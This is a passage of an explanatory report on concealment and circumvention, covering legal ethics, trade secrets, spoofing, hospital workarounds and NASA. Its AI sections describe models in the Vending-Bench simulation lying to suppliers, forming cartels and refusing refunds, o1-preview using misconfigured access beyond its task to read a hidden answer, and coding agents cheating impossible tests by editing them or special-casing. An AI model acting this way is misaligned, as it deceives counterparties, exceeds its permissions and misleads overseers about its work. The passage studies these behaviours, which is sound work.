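The decision leaves states free to write their own rules, and it doesn't settle how sure a lawyer must be that a client will lie. Whiteside had told his lawyer two different stories, but Justice Stevens warned that even an honest witness may later remember something new. Usually the lawyer can only infer that the client will lie. If a judge accepts that inference, the lawyer has in effect decided whether the client is honest, but if the judge asks for the evidence, the lawyer may have to reveal what the client said in confidence.

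Some courts, as a compromise, let a client who intends to lie tell his story without questions from his lawyer, who then leaves it out of her closing argument. This way she gives the lie little help. But a juror who notices that she has stopped asking questions may guess why, just as a negotiator can give away his limit by refusing to discuss it.

### Does a contest find the truth?

Defenders of adversarial trials say these drawbacks are justified because a contest is a good way to find the truth. Each side has a strong motive to look for evidence that helps it and for flaws in the other side's case. Lon Fuller and John Randall argued in a 1958 report for the American legal profession that a judge who investigated alone might settle on a theory early and then interpret all the evidence to fit it.

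Some experimental evidence supports this. In 1972 John Thibaut, Laurens Walker and Allan Lind reported that preconceptions about a case swayed people less after they heard opposing advocates than after they heard a single neutral presentation. But a year later the same researchers found a drawback in an experiment with law students playing lawyers. When the early evidence went against their clients, partisan lawyers searched harder than neutral ones, so the decision-maker got a more balanced picture than the facts justified.

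In *Lawyers and Justice* (1988), the philosopher David Luban doubts that a contest between opposing lawyers is a good way to find the truth. Lawyers may withhold good evidence and make reliable evidence look unreliable, which scientists who disagree are not supposed to do. It is also hard to check how often trials reach the truth, because there is seldom an independent record of what happened. Other countries have managed without such contests. According to *The Proof of Guilt*, continental lawyers studied and admired English criminal procedure for two centuries and borrowed the public oral hearing, but refused to copy the English way of examining witnesses.

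Luban would keep the adversary system, because he thinks it works about as well as the alternatives and replacing it would have serious drawbacks. But he rejects the excuse of a lawyer who harms someone and says she was only doing her job. That excuse can be no stronger than the case for the system that created the job, and being about as good as the alternatives is too weak a case to excuse a serious wrong.

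Stephen Pepper, a law professor, defended the lawyer's role in 1986 by arguing that people can't use the law without lawyers. If lawyers refused to do lawful things that they found immoral, their clients would have fewer rights in practice than on paper. This is a serious worry for someone with an unpopular cause, but it does little to justify what the defence lawyers did in *Spaulding*, because they never asked their clients what they wanted. Luban himself allows criminal defence lawyers much more partisanship, because the state is much more powerful than the person it accuses. On that view, Freedman's lawyer has a far better excuse for misleading a jury about an eyewitness than an insurer's lawyer has for hiding an aneurysm.

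## Firms and traders that hide their plans from rivals

A company has almost no duty to share information with its competitors, although in a lawsuit it has to give its opponent even documents that hurt its case. It can keep its recipes, costs and product plans secret, and it must try to keep some of them secret if it wants to be able to sue people who take them.

### Secrets the owner has to keep

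The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets a company sue in federal court over a stolen trade secret. Under the definition in the U.S. Code (2021), nearly any business or technical information can qualify, including formulas, designs and plans. But the information must be valuable because others don't know it and can't readily discover it, and the owner must have taken "reasonable measures" to keep it secret.

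If a paint company has a recipe for paint that dries in ten minutes, lets only six people see it and has each of them sign a confidentiality agreement, a chemist who takes it to a rival has probably taken a trade secret. She probably hasn't if every employee can open the file and sales staff email it to any customer who asks. Memorising the recipe instead of copying it wouldn't help her, since under the Ninth Circuit's jury instruction *23.16 Trade Secret—Defined*, information an employee has memorised can still be a trade secret. She can, however, take her general skill as a chemist to any employer.

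Keeping a recipe secret involves concealment but not deception. Most of the work is deciding who needs to know the recipe and not telling anyone else, which takes discipline rather than cunning. Someone also has to consider how a rival might get it, which is closer to what a security tester does.

The company could apply for a patent instead. A patent would let it stop others from using the recipe for about twenty years, but it would have to publish the recipe. *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets* (Cohen, Nelson and Walsh, 2000) reported a 1994 survey of 1,478 research labs in US manufacturing. Firms generally used several methods to protect the profits from their inventions. They relied most on secrecy and on getting to market first and, in most industries, least on patents.

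In later official surveys, companies also rated secrecy very important more often than patents. Among companies that performed or paid for research in 2022, at least 45% called trade secrets very important and 28.1% said the same of patents on inventions, down from 51.7% and 31.3% in 2018, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Importance of types of intellectual property protections to companies*.

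Most companies do no research, however. In the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Importance of intellectual property protection, by type*, which covers all 4.8 million US companies for 2018, only 8.6% called trade secrets very important and 80.6% called them not at all important. But a company with no use for trade secret law may still hide its plans, as a plumber does when he doesn't tell a rival what he is about to bid for a job.

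### Photographs from the air

In March 1969 somebody hired two photographers to fly over a plant that the chemical company DuPont was building at Beaumont, Texas. DuPont had developed a secret, unpatented way to make methanol, and because the plant had no roof yet, parts of the process were visible from above. The photographers took sixteen pictures and delivered them to their client. DuPont traced them that afternoon, but they refused to name the client, according to Casebriefsco's *E.I. Dupont Denemours & Company, Inc. v. Christopher*.

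DuPont sued the photographers, who said that they had flown in public airspace, hadn't trespassed and hadn't broken anyone's confidence. They hadn't lied to anyone at DuPont either. A federal appeals court still let the case go ahead in 1970. The law review note *Torts—Trade Secrets* summarises the decision as holding that photographing a plant from the air is an improper way to get a trade secret when the owner has no reasonable defence against it. The court thought that roofing over a half-built plant would have cost far too much to count as a reasonable precaution. It held that rivals could properly learn the secret by taking the product apart or doing their own research, or if DuPont chose to reveal it.

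The decision spares companies the expense of guarding against every method their rivals might think of. It is much less helpful to someone who wants to know in advance what she may do. The same flight over a finished plant or a car park would have been harmless, and a rival can't easily judge which defences a court will expect of the owner.

The 2016 Act is more specific, listing theft, bribery, misrepresentation, spying and persuading someone to break a duty of secrecy as improper means. It expressly permits independent research and reverse engineering (working out how a product was made by studying it). So an analyst at a rival paint company may buy the quick-drying paint and test it, or read the planning application for the new factory, but she may not phone the factory and pose as a safety inspector to get the recipe.

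A fair housing tester is allowed to tell much the same sort of lie, probably because the tester wants to find out whether a landlord is secretly turning away Black tenants, which the landlord has no right to do. The paint company, however, is entitled to keep its recipe secret.

### How to sell a million shares

Secrecy matters even more to a large investor, because a plan to trade can lose its value within seconds of others learning about it.

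Suppose a fund wants to sell a million shares that trade at about $20. The exchange displays an order book, a list of the prices at which people are offering to buy and sell. It contains offers to buy 5,000 shares at $20.00, another 5,000 at $19.99, and so on down, a cent at a time. If the fund sold everything at once, it would use up 200 of these offers, the last at $18.01. It would receive an average of $19.005 a share, or $19,005,000 in total, which is $995,000 less than it would get at $20 a share.

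Openly offering all one million shares at $20.01 wouldn't be much better. Buyers would see the large order and wait for the price to drop, and other owners would hurry to sell first.

So the fund splits the order, selling 5,000 shares roughly every four minutes for two days, which gives new buyers time to arrive. If it gets $19.95 a share on average, it receives $19,950,000, which is $945,000 more than from selling at once. It can also use an "iceberg" order, which displays 5,000 shares and hides the rest. Whenever someone buys the visible shares, the exchange's computer displays another 5,000. Exchanges offer such orders openly, usually on the condition that the hidden shares are sold only after everyone's visible shares at the same price.

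Other traders look for these patterns. If 5,000 shares keep reappearing at one price, somebody will guess that the full order is larger, so the fund's software varies the size and timing of its orders.

Now suppose the fund has 100,000 shares left and the price has fallen to $19.90. The manager enters orders to buy 300,000 shares at $19.88, though she doesn't want any. Other traders see what looks like a large buyer just below the market and pay $19.95 to get in before the price rises. She sells them her remaining shares and cancels the buy orders. She has made an extra $5,000 at the buyers' expense.

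Spoofing is making a bid or an offer while intending to withdraw it before it leads to a trade. Congress used that definition in 2010 when it banned spoofing by name in the futures markets, where people trade contracts to buy or sell something at a set price on a later date. In the stock market, prosecutors and regulators can pursue spoofing under general rules against fraud and manipulation.

### The conviction of Michael Coscia

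Michael Coscia, a commodities trader, was the first person a jury convicted under the ban. He had commissioned a program that placed small and large orders at the same time on opposite sides of the market, according to Justia's *United States v. Coscia* (2017). He wanted the small orders to go through, and used the large ones to create an illusion of supply or demand that would move the price towards the small ones. For example, the program would place a small order to buy alongside large orders to sell. Once he had bought, it could reverse the pattern to sell at a higher price. A judge sentenced him to 36 months in prison.

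Traders often cancel orders for honest reasons, and Coscia argued that the law was too vague to tell them apart from him. The appeals court disagreed, because prosecutors have to prove that a trader meant to cancel the order when he placed it. According to The Hedge Fund Journal, the court distinguished Coscia's orders from two common kinds that traders want to go through if a condition is met. A stop-loss order takes effect only if the price reaches a certain level, and a fill-or-kill order is cancelled automatically unless someone accepts all of it immediately.

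In Coscia's case, the trading program was evidence of what he intended. The Seventh Circuit's *United States v. Coscia* (2017) describes testimony from the program's designer that the large orders were meant to work like a decoy. The program cancelled them after a set time, usually in milliseconds, or as soon as anyone began to accept them, or once the small orders had gone through. On one exchange, traders accepted about 36% of Coscia's small orders, compared with 0.08% of his large ones.

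### Hiding an intention and signalling a false one

The effect on prices doesn't distinguish the fund's split orders from Coscia's large ones. Both left other traders with a poor idea of supply and demand and cost somebody money. Anyone who paid $19.95 for the fund's shares might have paid less if they had known how many the fund planned to sell.

The fund is willing to trade on every order it places, whereas Coscia used his large orders to signal a willingness to trade that he didn't have. Someone who sees the fund offering 5,000 shares can buy all 5,000. The fund doesn't disclose the rest, but traders know that iceberg orders exist, so they have little reason to assume that the visible shares are the only ones.

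His orders were real too, in that anyone quick enough could have accepted one and he would have had to honour it, but he had designed the program so that this would hardly ever happen. In *United States v. Smith*, three former JPMorgan traders argued that spoof orders couldn't be fraud because they didn't misrepresent an essential element of the bargain. The people who traded with them did get what they had agreed to buy at the agreed price, but the same appeals court rejected the argument in August 2025, as the law firm Quinn Emanuel reported.

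An order on an exchange is an actual offer, which makes it more reasonable to rely on than a negotiator's talk about what somebody might accept. This helps explain why the law bans spoofing but ordinarily lets a lawyer overstate the lowest price her client would take, although both are false signals about an intention. Coscia also misled strangers who had not chosen to bargain with him and couldn't ask him questions. If spoofing were legal, traders would learn to discount visible orders, as experienced negotiators discount a "final offer", and the order book would become nearly useless to everyone, including spoofers.

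The distinction between concealment and deception is less clear when the fund varies the size of its orders. The manager is concealing if she only wants to avoid giving herself away, but if she wants other traders to think the orders come from many small investors, she is deceiving them, even though she intends to carry out every trade. The law doesn't distinguish between these motives, and it is hard to see how it could, since the orders would be the same.

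### AI systems running a vending machine

In all these cases a person decided how far to go. The company Andon Labs tests what AI systems do when they make such decisions themselves. In its simulation *Vending-Bench 2*, a model gets $500 and a vending machine in San Francisco and runs the business for a year. The model finds wholesalers, haggles with them by email, sets prices and answers complaints. Some suppliers try to cheat it, deliveries come late and customers demand refunds.

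The instructions tell the model that its main goal is to maximise profits, and that only its bank balance at the end of the year will count. BusinessDay reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6, a model made by Anthropic, had been given a blunter instruction to do whatever it takes. Neither wording tells the model to lie. A human manager with the same instructions would still be expected to know that fixing prices with competitors is a crime.

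In September 2026 Andon Labs tested three new models, first alone and then against each other in an "arena" where they ran vending machines at the same location. Its *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning showed that it had made the number up. The rule is sensible because models often misremember prices.

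All three models lied to suppliers. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda, and its supplier refused to lower the price to $1.00. It then told a different supplier that it was paying $1.00, and the new supplier matched that price. In another run, it took about 21% off the prices it had really paid and presented the results as what its previous distributor had charged. xAI's Grok 4.7 told one supplier that another was charging $2.45 when the real price was $2.55. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol also kept goods that it hadn't been charged for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw. American lawyers may not invent a rival supplier's price, even in a negotiation.

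Opus 5.5 also refused customers refunds, and Grok refused most of them. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Claude Opus 5, tested in July, paid out $8.54 in refunds, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 in the same competition and still won. Inc. reported that Opus 4.6 had lied to customers about refunds.

The models treated rivals differently. Opus 4.6 organised a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3 and steered competitors to expensive suppliers, then months later denied doing so, according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*. Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its arena games. It also broke eleven agreements with competitors, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. According to TechFeed, after Opus 5 broke an agreement with Kimi K3, it kept quiet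 for a week while Kimi K3 lost business to cheaper rivals. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time.

### Whether the lying paid

The most profitable model Andon Labs had tested by September never lied, according to the company. Each model's balance is an average over five or six runs in which the model played alone.

| Model | Final balance | Conduct reported, alone or in the arena |
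|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it hadn't paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Invented rival bids, joined cartels, ignored complaints |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers, refused refunds, rejected cartels |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | Quoted prices truthfully |

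So a model can earn a lot in this simulation without lying. The table doesn't show that lying is unprofitable, because the models also differ in how well they plan, find suppliers and track stock. The false soda price was clearly profitable, at 35 cents a can. To measure how much lying earns, someone would need to run the same model many times with lying forbidden and many times without that rule.

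One comparison within a family of models seems to point the other way. Claude Opus 4.8 gave up most of the deception of earlier versions, apart from some price-fixing, and earned less than Opus 4.7. But Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that, at its highest setting, Opus 4.8 reasoned at about five times the length of Opus 4.7, so it had to replace its detailed memory of events with a summary more than twice as often. That could easily have cost it money. Its successor in the tests, Claude Fable 5, returned to deception by telling a supplier about a cheaper competing distributor that didn't exist, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*.

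Astra's record is also evidence of its choices rather than its abilities. It sometimes attacked targets outside its scope in the UK government's simulated security tests, so it evidently has some of the abilities involved. It still made more money than any other model, and did so without deceiving its suppliers.

### How far to trust the simulation

The simulation probably makes lying look safer than it is, because simulated suppliers can't sue, warn other suppliers or ask to see the competing quote in writing, as real ones can. A model that suspects it is in a simulation may also behave worse than it would with real customers, just as a kind person may be ruthless in a video game. According to TechFeed, Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs doesn't find this reassuring, because nobody has established that models can tell a test from real business as reliably as people can tell a game from life.

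Results also vary with the test. Five days before Andon Labs published its findings on Opus 5, Anthropic reported that the model had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models. Both reports could be accurate, since a model that is honest in a general audit may still lie when its only stated goal is a bank balance. A firm that wants to use a model for purchasing would learn more from a test with that kind of goal.

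The profits are harder to believe than the lies, because some real businesses run by AI systems have lost money. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI systems think up businesses and run them in the real world. Eight of the ventures listed there had made eleven sales and lost $1,142 between them. A real AI-run shop in San Francisco was also losing money, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

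An earlier, real vending machine went bankrupt because the AI system running it was too easy to deceive. Reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* talked it into giving away its entire stock. GPT-5.1 had a milder form of the same weakness in the simulation, where it trusted its suppliers too much and paid one that had already gone out of business. Even an honest buyer has to recognise a supplier's invented quote, which requires much of the same understanding of how people mislead each other as inventing one.

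## Workers who get around faulty systems and rules

Most work involves no rival, but people in nearly every job sometimes have to get past an obstacle, as a nurse does when her scanner can't read a label. Getting around obstacles is therefore probably the most widespread of the abilities this report covers, and the one onlookers are least likely to call dishonest.

### Nurses and bar codes

Many hospitals use bar codes to stop nurses from giving the wrong drug. The nurse scans her badge, the drug and the patient's wristband, and a computer compares them with the doctor's order. If something doesn't match, an alarm sounds or a warning appears. She can then correct the mistake, or override the alert and enter her reason. She can also override the system when a code won't scan.

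For *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems* (2008), Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues studied five American hospitals with such systems between 2003 and 2006. They watched nurses giving drugs, interviewed staff, sat in on meetings, took part in one hospital's formal analysis of what could go wrong, and reviewed a month of override records from four of the hospitals. They thought no single method would be enough, because people are reluctant to talk about skipping safety steps.

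They found 15 kinds of workaround. In seven, the nurse or doctor left out a step, for example by giving a drug without scanning the patient's wristband. In one, the nurse did things in the wrong order, such as recording a dose before the patient had swallowed it. The other seven changed a step or added one. Nurses made extra copies of patients' wristband codes and stuck them on doorframes, supply cupboards and the scanner, or wore them on their belts. Some scanned several patients' drugs in advance and carried them on one cart. Others muted the alarms to avoid disturbing patients.

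Koppel and colleagues also listed 31 causes of the workarounds, many of them ordinary breakdowns. Patients chewed their wristbands or soaked them. Batteries died, and computer carts were too big to fit into the rooms. A pharmacy sent two 20-milligram tablets when the scanner would accept only one 40-milligram tablet. Some bar codes were unreadable because somebody had covered them with labels reminding staff to scan them. The researchers found no malice behind any of the workarounds.

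According to the override records, nurses overrode the system for 10.3% of drugs and 4.2% of patients. In more than three quarters of the drug overrides, nurses said the code wouldn't scan. But these percentages don't measure how common workarounds were. They leave out workarounds that trigger no alert, such as scanning a copy of the code on the doorframe. They also include cases where a nurse overrode the system and truthfully explained why, which is much as its designers intended it to be used.

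The two nurses also leave different records. The override shows that nobody confirmed the patient's identity by scanning, while scanning the doorframe copy falsely records that somebody did. If the nurse only wanted to save time, the false record is a side effect of circumvention, but if she also wanted her manager to believe that she had checked the wristband, it is deception.

The checks she avoids do catch mistakes. Over a later year, the same four hospitals recorded 23,828 alerts after which the user apparently changed the drug or the patient instead of overriding the alert. Koppel and colleagues didn't measure how many patients the workarounds harmed, and the nurses knew someone was watching them, which probably made them more careful than usual. *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals* reduced this observer effect by using disguised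 observation in four Dutch hospitals between 2014 and 2016.

Better technology hasn't removed the causes of these workarounds. *Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies*, a later review, still lists unavailable devices, poor connections and inflexible software. Nurses work around other technology too. *Nurses’ workarounds in acute healthcare settings*, another review, describes them getting around infusion pumps, electronic records and systems for ordering tests. In one study it covers, nurses got around the duty to report errors by redefining what counted as an error, which looks more like evading a rule than coping with a breakdown.

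### Problems that nobody reports

Most obstacles at work are more ordinary than a safety alarm. In *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures*, Tucker and Edmondson (2003) watched 26 nurses for 239 hours at nine hospitals, nearly all chosen for their reputation for good nursing. They recorded 194 failures. Twenty-eight were errors, such as preparing a patient for a procedure she didn't need. The other 166 were problems, in which something a nurse needed was missing, wrong or broken, or something else got in her way. That is between five and six problems per eight-hour shift.

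For 93% of the problems, the nurse did what was needed to continue caring for the patient and took no further action. One nurse on a night shift ran out of clean sheets and took several sets from another unit. She took extra to help her colleagues, which may have left the other unit short. When security tags fell off newborns' ankles, nurses repeatedly searched the nursery for them, according to Harvard Gazette's *When problem-solving is a problem* (2002).

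In the remaining 7% of cases, the nurse at least told someone who could prevent a repeat. In one case, a new nurse in intensive care had moved a sleeping two-year-old to another unit and left him in his special bed, which intensive care needed back. Rather than just return the bed, the nurse who received him rang the intensive care manager, said she didn't want to get anyone in trouble, and explained what had happened.

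Coping with failures that the hospital could have fixed took nurses an average of 33 minutes a shift. Tucker and Edmondson argue that quick fixes also keep the failures going, because the people who could remove the cause never hear about it. They want employees to be "noisy complainers". This is good advice for a hospital, but its benefit to the nurse is less obvious. Seven in ten of the nurses they interviewed believed their manager expected them to cope alone, and one said her manager would answer a small problem with "Solve it yourself". Nurses also had little time to complain. Most of those observed for a whole shift stayed late without pay, by an average of 45 minutes.

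A nurse who fetches sheets from down the corridor needs to know where else the hospital keeps them, who will mind if she takes them and how long she can leave her patients. A lot of circumvention takes this kind of practical knowledge rather than cunning, which is a reason not to treat every workaround as evidence of a dangerous skill.

### What happens when workers follow every rule

Workers in a dispute sometimes slow an organisation down by doing exactly what their rules and contracts require. This is called a work-to-rule, and employers find it hard to punish because nobody has disobeyed. In July 1968 a new union of American air traffic controllers told its members to keep aircraft exactly as far apart as the regulations required. Long delays followed at the busiest airports.

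Working to rule would change nothing if the rules described how people really did the work. The tactic works because organisations depend on employees who skip pointless steps, interpret instructions sensibly and do things that nobody wrote down. An AI system that could only follow written procedures might therefore be a rather poor employee.

This evidence probably overstates how much work depends on breaking rules, because workers in a dispute choose the slowest reading of each rule and withdraw favours as well as shortcuts. A nurse working to rule would stop borrowing sheets, but she would also go home on time, and the hospital would notice the loss of her unpaid 45 minutes even if she had never broken a rule. A slowdown also doesn't show that the usual shortcuts were safe, since regulators had reasons for keeping aircraft apart.

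### Projects hidden from managers

Nurses who patch a problem seldom mean to keep their managers uninformed, but some industrial researchers deliberately hide unofficial projects from theirs. They wait until they have something to show, because a half-formed idea looks bad in a budget meeting and a manager may cancel it. The business literature calls this bootlegging. The researchers are hiding the work from their own employer, which has usually agreed to neither the project nor the secrecy.

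Paola Criscuolo, Ammon Salter and Anne Ter Wal studied bootlegging in *Going Underground* (2014). They found that researchers who did more of it tended to be more innovative, especially if they worked in successful units and had colleagues who also did it. But when the company was making its research process more formal, people who increased their bootlegging became less likely to innovate. Criscuolo and her colleagues were careful about the direction of causation, but it is hard to rule out that inventive people simply have more ideas worth hiding.

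David Packard, a founder of the electronics company Hewlett-Packard, gives an example of open defiance in *The HP Way* (1995). The engineer Chuck House kept working on a display monitor after being advised to abandon it. He showed a prototype to customers during his holiday, learned that they wanted it, and got it into production. The company sold more than 17,000, and Packard later gave him a medal for defiance. The example may not be typical, because founders are less likely to write about engineers who ignored them and lost money.

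A company can get much of the benefit of hidden projects without the secrecy by letting researchers spend some of their working time on projects they choose. This won't satisfy a researcher who needs more time or equipment than the company allows.

### How exceptions became normal at NASA

The space shuttle's booster rockets had rubber rings that sealed the joints between their sections. The designers assumed that hot gas wouldn't damage these rings, but after the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers found that the gas had eroded one. They studied the damage, concluded that the seal still had a comfortable margin and went on flying. On later flights they found more damage, some of it worse, and each time they expanded the range of damage they considered acceptable.

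On 27 January 1986, with a very cold night forecast, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against launching *Challenger* the next morning. NASA officials challenged the advice, and the engineers' own managers reversed it. *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan named this process the normalisation of deviance. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she showed that people at NASA had mostly followed the formal procedures for deciding that a risk was acceptable, and had documented what they did. She rejected the popular explanation that managers had knowingly broken safety rules to keep to a schedule.

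This makes the shuttle case more worrying than one of rule-breaking. The nurse with a bar code on her belt is hiding something, if only from the computer, but openness alone might not solve the problem. The shuttle engineers were open with one another and still gradually came to accept the damage. Each safe flight seemed to show that the damage was tolerable, when it showed only that the damage hadn't yet been fatal. A nurse who has scanned a bar code on the doorframe a hundred times without harming anyone has similarly weak evidence that the practice is safe.

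### A failed deployment at two in the morning

Whether a workaround is acceptable depends a good deal on whether the obstacle is an accidental fault or a deliberate control. An engineer on call for an online shop, for example, might find at two in the morning that an update to the payment service has failed halfway through and customers can't pay.

She may be able to restart the service from her own account. The crash is a fault, her job includes fixing it, and the log will record the restart. Few people would object, even if the usual restart button is broken and she has to use another approved route.

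Suppose an engineer needs a second engineer's approval for a restart during an update, and he isn't answering his phone. She knows his password and could log in as him to approve it herself. The required approval is a control, because the company wanted two people to think about the restart before it happened. Using his credentials would bypass that control and falsely record his approval in the log, which is deception. Even if she is right that he would have agreed, the company required his own judgement.

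Her third option is an emergency account. Many organisations keep one with unusually wide powers, called a "break glass" account after the pane over a fire alarm. Using the account alerts other people and records every step, and someone reviews the record afterwards. She still bypasses the missing approval, but with the permission of the company, which has decided in advance that a long outage may do more harm than an unapproved restart. British law similarly lets the police authorise an informant's crime before a commissioner hears of it.

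Emergency access works well only if someone reviews its use carefully afterward. The hospitals' override function follows the same principle, since the nurse gives her reason and the computer stores it. But Koppel and colleagues counted 31,772 explained drug overrides in one month, too many for any committee to review carefully. People were using the override for a tenth of all drugs, so it had become part of the routine.

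The engineer needs almost the same skill for all three options, because she has to find out what failed and what will bring it back each time. Only the last step differs, and whether it is right depends on permission, which isn't a technical matter. A company couldn't hire someone who was good at the first and third options but incapable of the second, so it relies on her being willing to leave his password alone.

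Willingness isn't always enough, because a worker can't always tell why she is blocked. Suppose she sees "access denied" on her screen at two in the morning. She would see the same message whether a manager had withdrawn her access because of a security concern the day before or a clean-up program had deleted her from a list by mistake. She can find out which only from someone who knows what happened, and that person is asleep at that hour.

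Some obstacles involve both a control and a fault. Scanning a patient's wristband is a control, and a torn wristband is a fault in it. The tear justifies skipping the scan, but the nurse still needs to confirm who the patient is. She can ask the patient's name, check it against the chart and record an override. It seems sensible to treat any broken control this way, by serving its purpose through other means and reporting the fault.

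### An AI system and a broken test machine

AI agents meet the same mixture of faults and controls. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) describes a case involving o1-preview, one of the company's first models trained to reason at length before answering. The version tested lacked some of the released version's safety training. To solve a hacking puzzle, the model had to break into a program on another machine and read hidden text. A bug in OpenAI's testing system prevented that machine from starting.

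The model searched for the missing machine and found that a configuration mistake gave it access to the controls for the test machines. It identified the broken one and briefly tried to work out why it had failed. When it couldn't repair the machine, it started a new copy with an instruction to print the hidden text, and read the answer.

OpenAI called this behaviour benign and within the range of troubleshooting it expected from models. It added that the episode reflected "key elements of instrumental convergence and power seeking". Instrumental convergence is the idea that very different goals give a system similar reasons to acquire resources and access. When its goal proved impossible, the model acquired more access than its task had given it and used that access to reach the goal in an unexpected way.

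Both descriptions fit. The dead machine was a fault, and so was the mistake that exposed the controls. OpenAI said that its security hadn't depended on that barrier, so the model arguably didn't bypass any security control. People would probably thank a technician for restarting a dead machine, but they would thank her less for printing the answer, because the exercise was meant to test whether she could break in. It would have been better to report that the puzzle was broken.

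That was an early and harmless case, unlike the intrusions during security tests in 2026. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) observed more generally that the persistence that makes long-running models useful also gives them more opportunities to take unwanted actions.

### Tests that no honest program can pass

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured how often coding agents, which write and repair software, get around an obstacle when they ought to stop. Programmers normally check software with automatic tests, each of which gives the program an input and compares the result with the right answer. The researchers took existing programming tasks and altered the tests to conflict with the written specification. If the specification implied that an input of 2 should give 4, they might change a test to require 5, or keep the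 original test and add a second one that required 5. No program that follows the specification can pass all the tests, so an agent that passes them has cheated.

This cheating is a form of reward hacking, which means getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. Some agents edited the tests, which their instructions forbade. Others wrote code that gave the expected answer only in the tested case.

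The spoiled test is also a faulty control. The right response is to leave it alone and say that it is wrong, as the strictest instructions told agents to do. OpenAI's GPT-5, the most capable model in the study, still cheated on 76% of the larger repair tasks with one changed test answer, but on only 2.9% of short problems of the same kind. On tasks with two contradictory tests, its cheating rate varied greatly with its instructions.

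| Tasks with contradictory tests | Instructions | GPT-5's cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| Short problems | Loose | 92% |
| Short problems | Strict: stop and explain if a test is wrong | 1% |
| Larger repairs | Loose | 66% |
| Larger repairs | Strict | 54% |
| Larger repairs | Strict, with a way to hand the task to a human | 9% |

The last row is the most useful. The ordinary set-up sent failed attempts back for another try, even though the agent's instructions were to stop if it found a bad test. Once the agent could end the task by flagging it for a human, most of the cheating disappeared. The cheating rate for OpenAI's o3 fell almost as much, from 49% to 12%, but the rate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 fell much less. Hospitals may show a similar pattern, since nurses also find it easier to report a problem when doing so means they no longer have to deal with it.

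*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) excluded from its benchmark 54 of the 348 larger tasks with one changed answer and 66 of the 348 with contradictory tests, because the researchers' changes had broken the test files. These exclusions make the exact percentages less certain, but they can hardly explain a fall from 54% to 9% on the same tasks.

Newer models differ widely in how often they cheat. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) tested five of them on 20 small tasks, for 600 episodes in total. Each task had four valid tests and one that contradicted the specification. The two Claude models never cheated, while GPT-5.6 cheated in 86% of its episodes, Qwen in 69% and DeepSeek in 65%. Telling the agents that a human auditor would review every change made no reliable difference.

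A single sentence saying that the specification took priority over the tests did make a difference. With it, seven models cheated in none of 280 episodes. The original instructions had told the agents to follow the specification, but also that the task would be accepted when all the tests passed, and the agents could not do both. Much of the cheating therefore looks like a choice between conflicting instructions rather than a determination to defeat a check. It doesn't look entirely innocent, though. A contractor who noticed that a client's instructions were contradictory would normally say so, whereas the three models that cheated recognised the conflict in 95% of their reasoning but clearly disclosed it in only 27% of cases.

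Researchers also have trouble deciding what to count. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) looked for suspicious patterns in the work of eight models on 20 tasks. On one task every model showed the same pattern, which the study concluded was better read as ordinary engineering.

How evaluators score cheating can change how capable a model seems. METR (2026) tried to estimate the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating attempts as failures and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. An employer who looked only at finished work would judge the model's ability to be closer to the higher figure. METR didn't trust any of its figures for the model.

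Cheating seems to be rarer in everyday use than on tasks built to provoke it. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that OpenAI examined real coding tasks from its own employees. In about one in 400, GPT-5.6 Sol did something that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. OpenAI attributed this partly to "overeagerness to complete the task", which also describes many workarounds in hospitals. At a rate of one in 400, a company whose agents did 10,000 tasks a day would have about 25 such incidents daily.

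### Shortcuts that spread between agents

Agents increasingly work in groups and read one another's work, so one agent can copy another's shortcut. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with programming problems that each had one faulty test. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. The rate was 94% among agents that saw a teammate's cheat labeled "accepted" in a shared record, and 4% among agents whose shared record contained only honest work.

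Rejecting the cheats had a limited effect. In one experiment an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of 172 agents that could see a cheat in the record went on to cheat. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread from neighbour to neighbour, starting with one planted cheater. The share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds, although nobody had labelled any of the cheats as accepted.

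Claude Opus 5.5 was again an exception and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. This may not hold for related models or other settings. Vaid cites another 2026 study in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

This resembles normalised deviance, though it happened much faster, because in both cases accepting one departure made the next more likely. Vaid compares it to people's tendency to do what they see others in their group doing. But the agents also copied cheats that were marked as rejected in the record, so some of them may simply have picked up a method that worked. The shuttle engineers, by contrast, spent years analysing why each new bit of damage was tolerable.

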